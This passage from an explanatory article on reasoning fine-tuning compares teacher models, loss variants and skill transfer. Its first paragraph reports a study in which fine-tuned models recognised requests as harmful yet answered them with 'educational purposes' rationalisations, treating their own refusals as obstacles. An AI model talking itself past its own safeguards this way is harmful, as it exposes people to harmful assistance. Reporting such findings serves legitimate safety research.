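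After training on the long solutions, the models also complied with harmful requests much more often. The increase was far smaller when the researchers left out the exploratory part. In many cases, the model noted that a request was harmful, then justified answering it "for educational purposes". A simple phrase-matching program found such justifications in 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to look for a way around every obstacle may treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

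Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, the reverse of what Huan and colleagues found for mathematics, science and coding. Neither comparison settles which method is better, because Ren and colleagues didn't equalise the total computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the choice of reward. But since the ranking changes with the set-up, the loss function alone is unlikely to explain it.

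### Which model wrote the solutions

Even among long solutions with correct answers, some are better training data than others. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept the solutions with correct answers. They fine-tuned four base models on each model's set of solutions, with the same settings and about the same number of steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

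| Base model | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | Solutions by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The models reached a lower training loss on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.6, but did worse on the tests. Those solutions contain many more easily predicted tokens, which lower the average loss even though the models learn little from them.

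Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two teachers explore. DeepSeek-R1 often starts on an alternative idea and drops it early, while gpt-oss-120b follows a line of deduction to its end. The fine-tuned models learned to do the same. Deleting random steps from the gpt-oss-120b solutions before training hurt performance badly, but deleting them from the DeepSeek-R1 solutions made little difference, so many of those steps must have been unnecessary. Removing the solutions that branched most often raised the average score by 3.6 points, even though it left less training data.

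Neither more training steps nor letting the models write up to 96,000 tokens closed the gap. All the tests were in mathematics, so the study shows that the teacher affects generalisation to harder problems in the same subject. The teacher's effect on transfer to logic or science is still untested.

It also qualifies Ren and colleagues' finding that exploratory solutions transfer well. Some exploration seems useful, since solutions without any gave much smaller gains in reasoning. But too much aimless exploration is harmful, especially for a model like Llama3.1-8B, which lost 21 points with the less suitable teacher.

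Other researchers have changed the loss itself. One method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, which protects existing habits but also weakens the lesson where the model has most to learn. Gu and colleagues instead ask how much the problem statement helps to predict each token. If p is the token's probability given the problem and the solution so far, and q is its probability given only the solution so far, their score is

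$$c = \frac{\ln p - \ln q}{-\ln q}$$

with negative values set to 0. A number that has a probability of 1% without the problem and 50% with it scores 0.85. A word like "therefore" that is equally likely either way scores 0. Training then concentrates on the tokens with high scores. Gu and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and coding, which suggests that the standard loss does waste some of its effort on wording. They trained and tested within the same subject each time, so they haven't shown that the method helps a model transfer from one subject to another.

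### A new skill or one the model already had

Ren and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence here that ordinary fine-tuning can transfer widely, but they are only indirect evidence about logic. Their tests of science, coding and general knowledge all involve some deduction, but also depend on facts and techniques from pretraining. A model could improve on GPQA-Diamond by writing longer answers and recalling more chemistry in them, without getting better at telling which conclusions follow from premises.

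The strong base models also probably had much of the skill already. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 coding problems instead of mathematics, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics. The model probably knew most of the mathematics it needed from pretraining, since the coding solutions can hardly have taught it. It more likely learned from them to work at a problem for longer, try different approaches and check the result. This would also explain why weaker models, which have less knowledge to draw on, gain so little from the same solutions.

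On this reading, fine-tuning a strong model works somewhat like showing it demonstrations that prompt it to use a rule it already knows, except that the effect lasts. This still counts as transfer, but it gives no reason to expect the same gain from a model that lacks the underlying knowledge, or on a rule of inference that pretraining never covered.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem before training helps show whether the training taught it a new skill or made an old one more reliable. If the model already solves a problem occasionally, training may only have made success more frequent. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* reports such results for reinforcement learning on logic. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts. After training on the deepest and most varied proofs, it solved 20. So the training did more than raise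 the success rate on problems the model already solved, although eight attempts are too few to show everything a model can do.

Researchers could apply the same check to fine-tuning, and to logic directly. Ren and colleagues have published their models, including versions saved during training, so anyone could run them on ZebraLogic, where Qwen3-4B did badly after fine-tuning on short proofs.
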